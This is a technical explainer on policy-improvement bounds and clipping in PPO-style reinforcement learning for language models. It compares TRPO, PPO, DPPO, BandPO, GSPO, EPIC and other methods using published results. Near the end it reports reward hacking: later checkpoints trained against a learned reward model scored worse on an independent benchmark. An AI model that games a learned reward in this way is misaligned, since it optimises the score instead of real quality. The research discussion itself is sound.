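### Why maximising the bound never makes the policy worse

The error in the example grows with the square of the change, and this holds generally. The proofs measure the change by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the example it is $d$ for each sentence. Let $D$ be its largest value over all states. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that

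$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D^2$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Their proof lets both policies draw from the same random numbers, so that they choose the same action with probability at least $1 - D$. Until their first disagreement, the two policies have visited the same states, so the surrogate counts the effect of that disagreement correctly. An error requires a second disagreement, and the probability of two is of order $D^2$.

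Language-model training usually has no discount, and at $\gamma = 1$ this penalty is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens whose rewards have a largest absolute value of $R_{\max}$:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - 2R_{\max}\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

The proof starts from an exact formula for the surrogate's error, which multiplies the change at each token by the change in everything after it. The total variation between two distributions over the rest of a response is at most the sum of the token-level values, so it can't exceed $(T-t)D$. Summing the resulting error bounds over all tokens gives the penalty. For the two sentences with warnings, $T = 2$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, so the penalty is $4d^2$, a third larger than the true error of $3d^2$.

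Let $M(\pi)$ be the right-hand side. If the policy doesn't change, the surrogate and the penalty are both zero, so $M(\mu) = 0$. The policy that maximises $M$ therefore has $M(\pi) \ge 0$. The true improvement is at least $M(\pi)$, so the new policy can't be worse than the old one.

In the example, the lower bound $d - 4d^2$ is largest at $d = 0.125$, where it guarantees a gain of at least 0.0625. The actual gain is 0.078. Fresh samples from the new policy can then be used to build a new bound and repeat the step. Each round moves $p$ three quarters of the remaining distance to its best value, 2/3, so it never overshoots.

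No real training run meets the guarantee's conditions. The guarantee assumes exact advantages, while training uses noisy estimates. $D$ is a maximum over every possible state, including those that never appear in a batch. With a learned reward, the guarantee applies only to the reward model's scores.

### How TRPO limits each update

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the algorithm from the 2015 paper, doesn't use the theoretical penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages of at most 1, the coefficient of $D^2$ is 39,600, which would make the steps tiny. TRPO instead maximises the surrogate under a fixed limit on KL divergence:

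$$\max_\pi\, L_\mu(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le \delta$$

A limit on KL divergence also limits total variation, because $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}$. A KL divergence of 0.01, the value of $\delta$ in the TRPO paper's experiments, allows a total variation of at most about 0.07. TRPO limits the average KL divergence over sampled states because there are too many states to check each one. Using the average was a heuristic at first, but *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived an improvement bound based on average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used a similar bound to limit how much worse a TRPO step can make the policy. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, 2023) kept the guarantee by limiting the largest advantage-weighted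 ratio instead of the divergence.

To solve the constrained problem, TRPO approximates the KL divergence by $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy changes when the weights move slightly in each direction. If $g$ is the gradient of the surrogate, the best direction is $s = F^{-1}g$, and multiplying $s$ by $\sqrt{2\delta/(s^\top F s)}$ brings the approximate KL divergence to its limit $\delta$. $F$ has a row and a column for every weight, so TRPO never builds it. Instead, TRPO finds $s$ with the conjugate gradient method, using about ten products of $F$ with a vector.

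A policy with a single weight $\theta$ illustrates the effect. If $p = \sigma(\theta)$, then $F = p(1-p)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, TRPO can change $\theta$ by 0.28 when $p$ is 0.5, but by 1.42 when $p$ is 0.99, because the probabilities change much less with $\theta$ there. Plain gradient ascent doesn't adjust its steps this way. But the quadratic formula is only approximate, and lowering $\theta$ by 1.42 from $p = 0.99$ gives a KL divergence of 0.017, above the limit of 0.01. TRPO therefore computes the actual KL divergence and surrogate, and shrinks the step until the divergence is within the limit and the surrogate improves. Without this check, Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw steps that ruined the policy.

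*Trust Region Policy Optimization* tested TRPO on simulated robots, with rewards from the simulator. TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, while a version with a fixed penalty coefficient never learned to hop or walk forwards. The networks in the paper's experiments were small, with at most 33,500 weights. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls TRPO highly inefficient because it has to solve a constrained problem at every update.

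### PPO's clipped objective

PPO replaces the constraint with a change to the objective, so ordinary gradient methods such as Adam can optimise it:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the clip range, typically 0.2, so the limits on the ratio are 0.8 and 1.2. Inside these limits the two terms are equal, and every token has its normal gradient. Outside them, the gradient depends on the sign of the advantage:

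| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the token's probability |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the token's probability |

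The gradient disappears only when a token has already moved past a limit in the direction its advantage favours. A token can also move the wrong way, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. The minimum keeps the gradient in that case, so later updates can reverse the move. Wang, He and colleagues tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) and found that it worked extremely badly.

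In the example with two warnings, clipping takes effect when $p$ reaches 0.6, where the ratio is 1.2 for including a warning and 0.8 for leaving one out. Beyond that point, every sample that would raise $p$ has zero gradient, and the remaining samples lower $p$. The policy settles near 0.6, with an expected reward of 0.32, close to the maximum of 0.33.

At the first gradient step on a new batch, every probability ratio between the new and old policies is 1, so clipping has no effect. PPO with only one gradient step per batch is therefore a plain policy gradient method.

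The 2017 paper compared PPO's objective with alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, again with rewards from the simulator. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 is the best result on each task. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best KL penalty scored 0.74. The algorithm doubled this penalty's coefficient when the divergence from the sampling policy was too far above a target and halved it when the divergence was too far below. (The usual RLHF penalty measures divergence from the frozen reference model.) With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, because the trained policy was much worse than a random one on one task.

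### Do the bounds certify a real run?

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, responses are 1,000 tokens long and the total variation is 0.01 at each token, the penalty in Qi and colleagues' bound is $2 \times 1{,}000 \times 999 \times 0.01^2$, or about 200. An update can raise the expected reward by at most 2, so the bound guarantees nothing.

They also derived a second bound, which they recommend for long responses because its penalty doesn't grow with the square of the length:

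$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - 4R_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t)\Big]$$

With the same numbers, this penalty is smaller, at 40, but the second bound can never guarantee an improvement. Total variation is half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$, so the surrogate is at most $2R_{\max}$ times the summed total variation, which is 20 here. The penalty is therefore always at least twice the predicted gain. The bound can only limit how much worse the policy might get, and in this case that limit adds no information because the expected reward can't fall by more than 2 anyway.

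The first bound can guarantee an improvement only for very small updates. For 1,000 tokens, $D$ would have to be below about 0.001 even if every change in probability raised the reward as much as possible. If the surrogate's gain is 1% of that maximum, $D$ must be below 0.00001, and the largest gain the bound can guarantee is 0.00005. PPO's usual clip range allows much larger updates. If every token's ratio were 0.8 or 1.2, the total variation would be 0.1 and the first penalty about 20,000.

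The bounds are this loose because they assume that every pair of changes in a response interacts in the most harmful way possible. Two redundant warnings do interact badly, but most pairs of tokens in a long answer probably don't. The theory therefore supports the general approach of maximising the surrogate while staying near the policy that produced the samples, but the values of $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ come from experiments. New algorithms for language models still start from the same bound, as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does.

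### Reward scale in the bounds

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies both the surrogate and $R_{\max}$ by 10, so the whole bound grows tenfold and the same policy maximises it. PPO's clip range, unlike the coefficient $\beta$ of the KL penalty, also doesn't need to be adjusted when rewards are rescaled, because it limits a ratio of probabilities rather than an amount of reward.

The penalty depends on the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward, but this is easy to correct. If rewards lie between 100 and 102, $R_{\max}$ is 102. Subtracting 101 from every reward reduces $R_{\max}$ to 1 and makes the penalty about a hundred times smaller, without changing the surrogate or the true improvement.

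Extreme rewards are harder to deal with. Suppose that in the example with warnings, the reward model also assigns 50 to one strange response and −50 to another, both of which the policy almost never produces. The surrogate hardly changes, but $R_{\max}$ rises from 1 to 50. The best step under the bound shrinks from 0.125 to 0.0025, and the guaranteed gain falls from 0.0625 to 0.00125. Rescaling can't fix this, because it shrinks the useful differences as much as the extremes. Clipping the rewards to the range from −1 to 1 restores the original bound, which is another reason to put a loose limit on learned rewards.

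### Does clipping keep the policy close?

Wang and colleagues showed that PPO enforces neither its own limit on the ratio nor a limit on KL divergence. Clipping removes a token's own gradient, but the token's probability still changes when other samples change the shared weights. If the total gradient points in a direction that moves the clipped token's ratio further past the limit, a small enough step will worsen the violation. Over a million samples from simulated control tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios rose above 4, although the limit was 1.2. Momentum in the optimiser can add to the effect, because it carries earlier gradients forward.

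They also show that KL divergence can be infinite even when the sampled token's ratio stays within the limits. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an update changes these to 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0. If the first token was sampled, its ratio is exactly 1, as if the policy had not changed, but the KL divergence grows without bound as the third probability approaches 0.

This sounds worse than it is, because the improvement bound only needs total variation, which is 0.2 in this case. But clipping doesn't reliably limit total variation either. If the sampled token had a probability of 0.01 and the other two had 0.98 and 0.01, an update could swap those two without changing the ratio at all, for a total variation of 0.97. Language models are especially exposed to this, because most prefixes occur only once in a batch, so PPO checks one token out of a vocabulary of many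 thousands. (The ratio is also a poor measure for very rare and very common tokens.)

Wang and colleagues propose Truly PPO, which applies a KL penalty once the divergence at a state exceeds a threshold. This penalty pushes the policy back, whereas clipping only stops pushing it away. They report better performance than PPO on their benchmark tasks, but they also conclude that ordinary clipping, though imperfect, does a lot to restrain the policy and keep training stable.

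### How much of PPO's success comes from clipping?

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that the standard PPO code contained nine techniques that the original paper had barely mentioned or left out. One was reward scaling, which divides each reward by a running standard deviation of discounted reward totals. Others included clipping the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training and limiting the gradient norm. They removed these techniques from PPO, added them to TRPO, and also trained PPO without clipping. The table gives average rewards on three simulated robots, with at least 80 trained agents behind each estimate:

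| Method | Limit on updates | Extra techniques | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, minimal | Clipping | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO, unclipped | None | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL limit | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO, extended | KL limit | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extra techniques closed about half of TRPO's gap to PPO on Walker and 90% of it on Hopper, and put TRPO well ahead on Humanoid. Unclipped PPO beat the minimal version with clipping on all three robots. It was 13% worse than full PPO on Walker, 6% worse on Hopper and slightly better on Humanoid.

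This seems to contradict the score of −0.39 for unclipped training in the 2017 paper, but the learning rates probably explain the difference. The 2017 comparison removed clipping without changing the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method, and the best rates for unclipped PPO were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for full PPO. Small steps can partly substitute for clipping. In their measurements on Humanoid, well-tuned PPO also kept the average KL divergence between successive policies small, even though its largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit. They argue that the optimiser's settings determine how far the policy moves at least as much as the clipped objective does.

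Later experiments suggest that a low learning rate isn't enough to keep language model training stable. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, taking four gradient steps per batch. Learning rates for this kind of training are often around $10^{-6}$, yet the methods without a trust region still collapsed as the probabilities from the training and generation software diverged. Methods that limited the divergence directly stayed stable and reached nearly perfect scores.

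Clipping doesn't make unlimited reuse of samples safe either. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems and varied how many times each batch was reused. Training with GRPO's usual clipping became unstable at about 8 passes over each batch and had collapsed in most configurations by 16. Both experiments used rewards from a checker, so they don't show how many passes would be safe with a noisier learned reward.

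## Why does clipping work poorly for language models, and what can replace it?

PPO measures how far the policy has moved at each position in a response by checking only the token that the old policy sampled. Qi and colleagues argue that this check works poorly for language models because their vocabularies contain many tokens with very low probabilities. Their method instead estimates the change in the whole distribution. Other researchers attribute the problem to different parts of clipping, such as its sudden cut-off or its focus on single tokens, and have replaced those parts.

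### What a token's ratio leaves out

If an update raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio of new to old probability is 100. This is far above the usual limit of 1.2, so PPO stops reinforcing the token, although its probability has risen by only about one percentage point. If another update lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808. This is just inside the limit of 0.8, so PPO can keep lowering the probability, although it has already fallen by 19 percentage points.

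The mismatch arises because total variation depends on the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens from the old policy $\mu$, while PPO applies its limit to each sampled token separately. If a token had probability $p$ under $\mu$, its probability has changed by $p\,|\rho_t - 1|$, so the same limit allows larger changes for common tokens than for rare ones. With a limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can change by 0.1, while one with probability 0.0001 can change by only 0.00002. If clipping enforced this limit exactly, raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 in steps of 20% would take 26 batches, and the policy would have to sample that token in every batch.

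To see which tokens clipping affects, Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and made two lists of the tokens clipped most often. The lists include many numbers and mathematical symbols, and words that organise an argument, such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". They conclude that clipping blocks learning on the tokens that matter most for reasoning. The lists are weak evidence for this because they don't adjust for how common each token is, and "the" is near the top of both.

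In their next, more convincing experiment, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. When they removed both ratio limits for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1, the reward rose substantially faster and training stayed stable. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept the policy's choices varied but brought little extra speed. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell.

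### Measuring the change in the distribution

Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), multiplies each token's term in the surrogate objective by a mask:

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t > 0,\ \rho_t > 1 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 0 & \text{if } A_t < 0,\ \rho_t < 1 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D_t$ is the divergence between the old and new distributions over the next token, and $\delta$ is its limit. As in PPO, the gradient becomes zero only when a token's probability has already moved in the direction given by the sign of its advantage. Replacing $D_t$ with $|\rho_t - 1|$ recovers PPO.

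An exact $D_t$ would require both policies' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, which takes too much memory. Qi and colleagues propose two approximations. The simpler one treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. Total variation is then just the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\mu(y_t \mid s_t) - \pi(y_t \mid s_t)|$, and the KL divergence is

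$$p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the token's old and new probabilities. The top-K approximation keeps the 20 most likely tokens separate, along with the sampled one, and merges the rest. Merging outcomes can hide a change but can't create one, so neither approximation overestimates the divergence.

The top-K version misses little. In a run with a learned reward, the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. The two-outcome version can miss large changes because, like PPO's ratio, it doesn't measure probability that moves between unsampled tokens. But on mathematics problems, training with the top-K version worked no better than training with the two-outcome version, so these missed changes probably weren't a serious problem there.

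This table shows how far a sampled token's probability can move before the token loses its gradient. Qi and colleagues used the limits of 0.2 for total variation and 0.05 for KL divergence in their large runs.

| Old probability | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | Two-outcome total variation up to 0.2 | Two-outcome KL up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.05 |
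| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

Both versions of DPPO give rare tokens far more room than clipping does. Only the KL version is stricter with very likely tokens. A total variation limit of 0.2 is never tighter than a 20% limit on the ratio, and it even permits the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues use to show that clipping is too lax. (A limit of 0.15, which they used in smaller tests, would catch it.)

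### The updates behind the collapse

In Qi and colleagues' stability test on the 1,460 solvable problems, DPPO stayed stable while a policy gradient with no trust region collapsed. To find out which updates caused the collapse, they added as little masking as they could to the unconstrained method. The mask removed a token's gradient only if its advantage was negative and its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This mask kept training stable, but one with a threshold of 0.8 did not. At most 0.5% of updates met the first mask's conditions, and the reward became more erratic as their share grew. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability can corrupt what the model has learned.

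Because the experiment changed the updates directly, it is good evidence that a few extreme penalties drove the collapse, at least in this 1.5-billion-parameter model. But it doesn't show that DPPO is better than clipping. If a token's probability falls by 0.5 or more, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is at most 0.5, so PPO's lower limit of 0.8 would remove the same gradients, provided the old probability comes from the policy that actually generated the sample.

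### Five large runs

The large runs used about 13,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, and models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with two alternatives: GRPO with a raised upper limit, and CISPO, which has no limit. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores in all five settings. Training collapsed in one setting with GRPO and in another with CISPO.

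In four of the five settings, the total variation version used a limit of 0.2. GRPO's ratio limits were 0.8 and 1.27, so the total variation version was stricter only about raising the probability of tokens that started between 0.74 and 0.80. Its advantage must therefore come almost entirely from allowing larger changes in token probabilities. This supports the argument that clipping is too strict with rare tokens, and it fits the experiment that removed the limits on those tokens. These runs give little support to the claim that clipping allows dangerously large changes to likely tokens.

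DPPO also gave similar results with total variation limits from 0.10 to 0.20 and with KL limits from 0.05 to 0.15, while GRPO's results varied more with its upper limit. In smaller tests on a model from the Llama family and on puzzles such as Sudoku, DPPO beat ratio clipping in most settings.

### What the alternatives change

Several other methods keep the ratio but change its limits, or what happens beyond them. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the limits depend on the token's probability. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies limits to everything written so far instead of to one token. The table compares these methods with the others in this section.

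| Method | What it measures | Beyond the limit | Reward in the experiments below |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | Token's ratio | No gradient | Checker and learned |
| DAPO | Token's ratio, with a higher upper limit | No gradient | Checker |
| BandPO | Token's ratio, with limits that depend on its probability | No gradient | Checker |
| DPPO | Divergence between next-token distributions | No gradient | Checker and learned |
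| CISPO | Token's ratio | Gradient remains, with a capped weight | Checker |
| SAPO | Token's ratio | Gradient fades gradually | Checker |
| Clipping-Free Policy Optimization | Token's ratio | Gradient pulls the token back | Checker and learned |
| GSPO | Average ratio over the whole response | No gradient for the whole response | Checker |
| EPIC | Combined ratio of all tokens so far | No gradient | Checker |

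### Different limits for different tokens

DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, raises PPO's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, a change often called Clip-Higher. This lets the policy reinforce unlikely tokens slightly more, but the allowed increase is still smaller for less likely tokens. A token at 0.08 can rise by 0.022 instead of 0.016. Li and colleagues point out that letting it rise by 0.4 would require an upper limit of 6, which would not restrict increases for a token at 0.8.

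BandPO instead asks how large or small the token's ratio can be in any distribution within a divergence $\delta$ of the old one. For total variation, the limits on the ratio are

$$1 - \frac{\delta}{p} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + \frac{\delta}{p}$$

Multiplying by $p$ turns these into a limit of $\delta$ on the change in the token's probability, which is DPPO's two-outcome rule. The KL versions also match. The most extreme distribution within the limit scales the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor, so BandPO solves the two-outcome KL formula for $q$. BandPO's recommended limit is also 0.05. Its experiments are in effect a second test of DPPO's rule, by a different group.

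Li and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems, using rewards from a checker. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent on three competitions (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), with 32 answers per question. In the last column, BandPO's upper limit for likely tokens is as loose as DAPO's.

| Model size | GRPO | GRPO with Clip-Higher | BandPO | BandPO, looser for likely tokens |
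|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
| 3 billion | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| 7 billion | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| 8 billion | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

BandPO did best with all four models, but in two cases it beat Clip-Higher by only about a point. Loosening the limits on likely tokens lowered every score by 0.2 to 1.5 points (last column), which is the best evidence that these tokens need tighter limits. The choice of $\delta$ also mattered more than in Qi and colleagues' tests. With the 3-billion-parameter model, KL limits of 0.03 and 0.10 gave scores of 20.4 and 20.3, no better than Clip-Higher.

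On the 3-billion-parameter model, entropy at the end of training was about 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with ordinary clipping. In the first 50 steps with ordinary clipping, up to 60% of clipped tokens had a probability below 0.2 and had reached the upper limit. BandPO clipped almost no such tokens, but it clipped about as many tokens overall because its limits were tighter for likely tokens.

Li and colleagues found that Clip-Higher kept entropy at a healthy level, similar to BandPO's, but Qi and colleagues found that entropy became excessive in all five of their large runs with it. Both results could be right, because Qi and colleagues mostly trained much larger models and took up to eight gradient steps per batch instead of four.

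CISPO goes furthest in protecting rare tokens. It keeps every token's gradient and multiplies it by the ratio or by a fixed maximum, whichever is smaller. With a maximum of 5, a token whose ratio has reached 100 is still reinforced with a weight of 5, whereas PPO would give it no gradient. CISPO collapsed in Qi and colleagues' stability test and in one of their large runs, so capping the weights doesn't replace a trust region. The cap limits how much one sample can contribute to an update, but CISPO doesn't stop repeated updates from moving the policy further in the same direction.

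### Softer limits

PPO cuts a token's gradient from its full value to zero as soon as the ratio crosses the clipping limit. SAPO uses a sigmoid function to reduce the gradient gradually as the ratio moves away from 1, so a token can contribute to training for longer. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), who did not develop SAPO, tested it in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* while looking for a way to train the first stage of their own method. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and trained with each method on this fixed batch until performance began to fall.

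| Method | Qwen3, 4 billion | Nanbeige4, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| PPO | 68.1 | 73.9 |
| GRPO | 69.0 | 73.6 |
| SAPO | 69.9 | 76.2 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 72.9 | 76.7 |

The scores are average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks. SAPO beat both clipping methods, but its lead over GRPO on the Qwen model was only 0.9 points. A cross-entropy loss, which trains the log-ratio between the new and old policies to predict whether an answer is correct, scored higher still. Chen and colleagues credit the sigmoid that SAPO and the cross-entropy loss share. They used one of the five benchmarks to choose settings. They also trained on a single fixed batch, which is unusual, so the results are better evidence about reusing data than about a normal run.

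Clipping-Free Policy Optimization, by Çağatan and colleagues, takes its objective from *Simple Policy Optimization* and replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty on each token:

$$\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

For an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the slope of this expression falls from 1 at a ratio of 1 to 0.5 at 1.1 and 0 at the limit of 1.2. At 1.5 it is −1.5, so the gradient pushes the token's ratio back towards the limit. PPO's slope stays at 1 up to 1.2 and is 0 after that, so it doesn't slow the ratio near the limit or bring it back afterwards.

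The penalty still uses the ratio, so Qi and colleagues' criticism applies to it. For the token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the slope is −494, a very strong pull against a change of about one percentage point. If only the choice of measure mattered, this method should be worse than clipping.

When Çağatan and colleagues tested batch reuse, GRPO became unstable, while their method, CFPO, was more stable. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

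| Passes | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, CFPO | 3B, GRPO | 3B, CFPO | 7B, GRPO | 7B, CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| 4 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 64.8 | 61.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 53.0 | 46.2 | 59.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 38.0 | 22.0 | 60.4 | 0.2 | 20.6 |

At 16 passes, the new method also broke down for two of the three models. Its best scores are about level with GRPO's. Neither method gained much from more than four passes, so the extra stability mostly helps at pass counts one wouldn't choose anyway. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the new method did worse than GRPO for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, partly because the models trained with it more often left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language.

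The size of each policy change doesn't seem to explain the difference in stability. In further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence between successive policies was similar for the two methods, even though GRPO became unstable at high reuse and the new method kept entropy higher.

### Limits on responses and prefixes

The surrogate objective leaves out the correction for earlier tokens, so small changes can accumulate without any token's ratio reaching the clipping limit. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, each ratio is only 1.01, but the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

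GSPO, another 2025 method, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and its limits have to be narrow. In the experiments in *EPIC* they were 0.9997 and 1.0004, which allow a 1,000-token response to become about 49% more likely or 26% less likely. GSPO would therefore stop reinforcing the response in the example above. But it is still sensitive to rare tokens, because a single one that becomes 100 times as likely is enough to remove the gradient from all 1,000. It can also miss large changes, since a token that doubles in probability cancels one that halves.

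EPIC takes a middle course. At position $t$ it multiplies the ratios of all the tokens so far to get $r_t$, and stops reinforcing the current token if $r_t$ is above 1 and

$$r_t - 1 - \log r_t > \frac{t\,\delta}{\bar{p}_t}$$

where $\bar{p}_t$ is the geometric mean of those tokens' old probabilities. Averaged over samples from the old policy, the left-hand side is exactly the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over the first $t$ tokens. The allowance grows with $t$ because longer texts have more room to diverge, and it is larger for texts made of unlikely tokens. A similar rule with a smaller $\delta$ limits how far the probability can fall.

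If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, with $\bar{p}_t = 0.8$ and the paper's upper $\delta$ of 0.002, EPIC keeps the gradients of the first 43 tokens and clips the rest. Token-level clipping would keep the gradients of all 1,000 tokens, and GSPO would keep none.

The paper derives EPIC from an exact formula for policy improvement that weights each token's advantage by $r_t$. The training objective uses the $t$-th root of $r_t$ instead, because the full product $r_t$ causes spikes in the gradient, so the formula doesn't guarantee that EPIC's updates improve the policy.

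Li and colleagues compared EPIC with other methods on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using mathematics problems, a checker's reward and eight gradient steps per batch. Averaged over four competitions and three runs, the scores were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% |
| GSPO | 32.8% |
| DAPO | 35.5% |
| EPIC | 39.3% |

For every method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same four competitions, which inflates all the scores and may favour methods whose performance fluctuates more. They also left the other methods at their published limits. EPIC's lead of almost four points over DAPO is still larger than most of the differences in this section, but the comparison didn't include DPPO or BandPO. Qi and colleagues used the same base model but different training and evaluation settings, so we can't use the two papers' scores to rank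 EPIC against DPPO.

DAPO, whose main change to clipping is a higher upper limit, beat GRPO by almost seven points and GSPO by almost three. This result is stronger evidence because it comes from a group promoting a different method. It makes it hard to argue that training a mixture-of-experts model requires abandoning token-level limits. Developers are also divided. According to Li and colleagues, Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld and Harvey Tenet, all released in 2026, use GSPO, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use GRPO's token-level clipping.

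### Results with learned rewards

When a checker computes the reward, a method that raises it faster is usually better, but with a learned reward a faster rise can also mean earlier over-optimisation. Among the alternatives here, only DPPO and Clipping-Free Policy Optimization come with experiments on learned rewards.

Qi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on general prompts, scored by a Skywork reward model that had learned from preferences. DPPO raised the learned reward faster than GRPO and reached a higher final value in both runs. Neither result shows whether the answers got better. In a third run, with the Qwen model and other prompts, they also measured quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, after 150 steps:

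| Model | Learned reward | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

By step 450, the learned reward had risen to 45.2 with GRPO and 70.3 with DPPO, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and therefore report step 150, so they chose the checkpoint using the same benchmark they report. DPPO's reward at step 150 was already higher than GRPO's at step 450. DPPO's better win rate may therefore reflect faster progress along a similar path, and an engineer who switches from GRPO would need to watch for over-optimisation earlier in the run.

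Çağatan and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with RLOO advantages, a reward model learned from human preferences, and a KL coefficient of only 0.0001. They compared clipping with a quadratic penalty and kept everything else the same. The learned reward rose more slowly with the quadratic penalty, but responses stayed about the same length, whereas they grew longer with clipping.

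| Measure | Before training | Clipping | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
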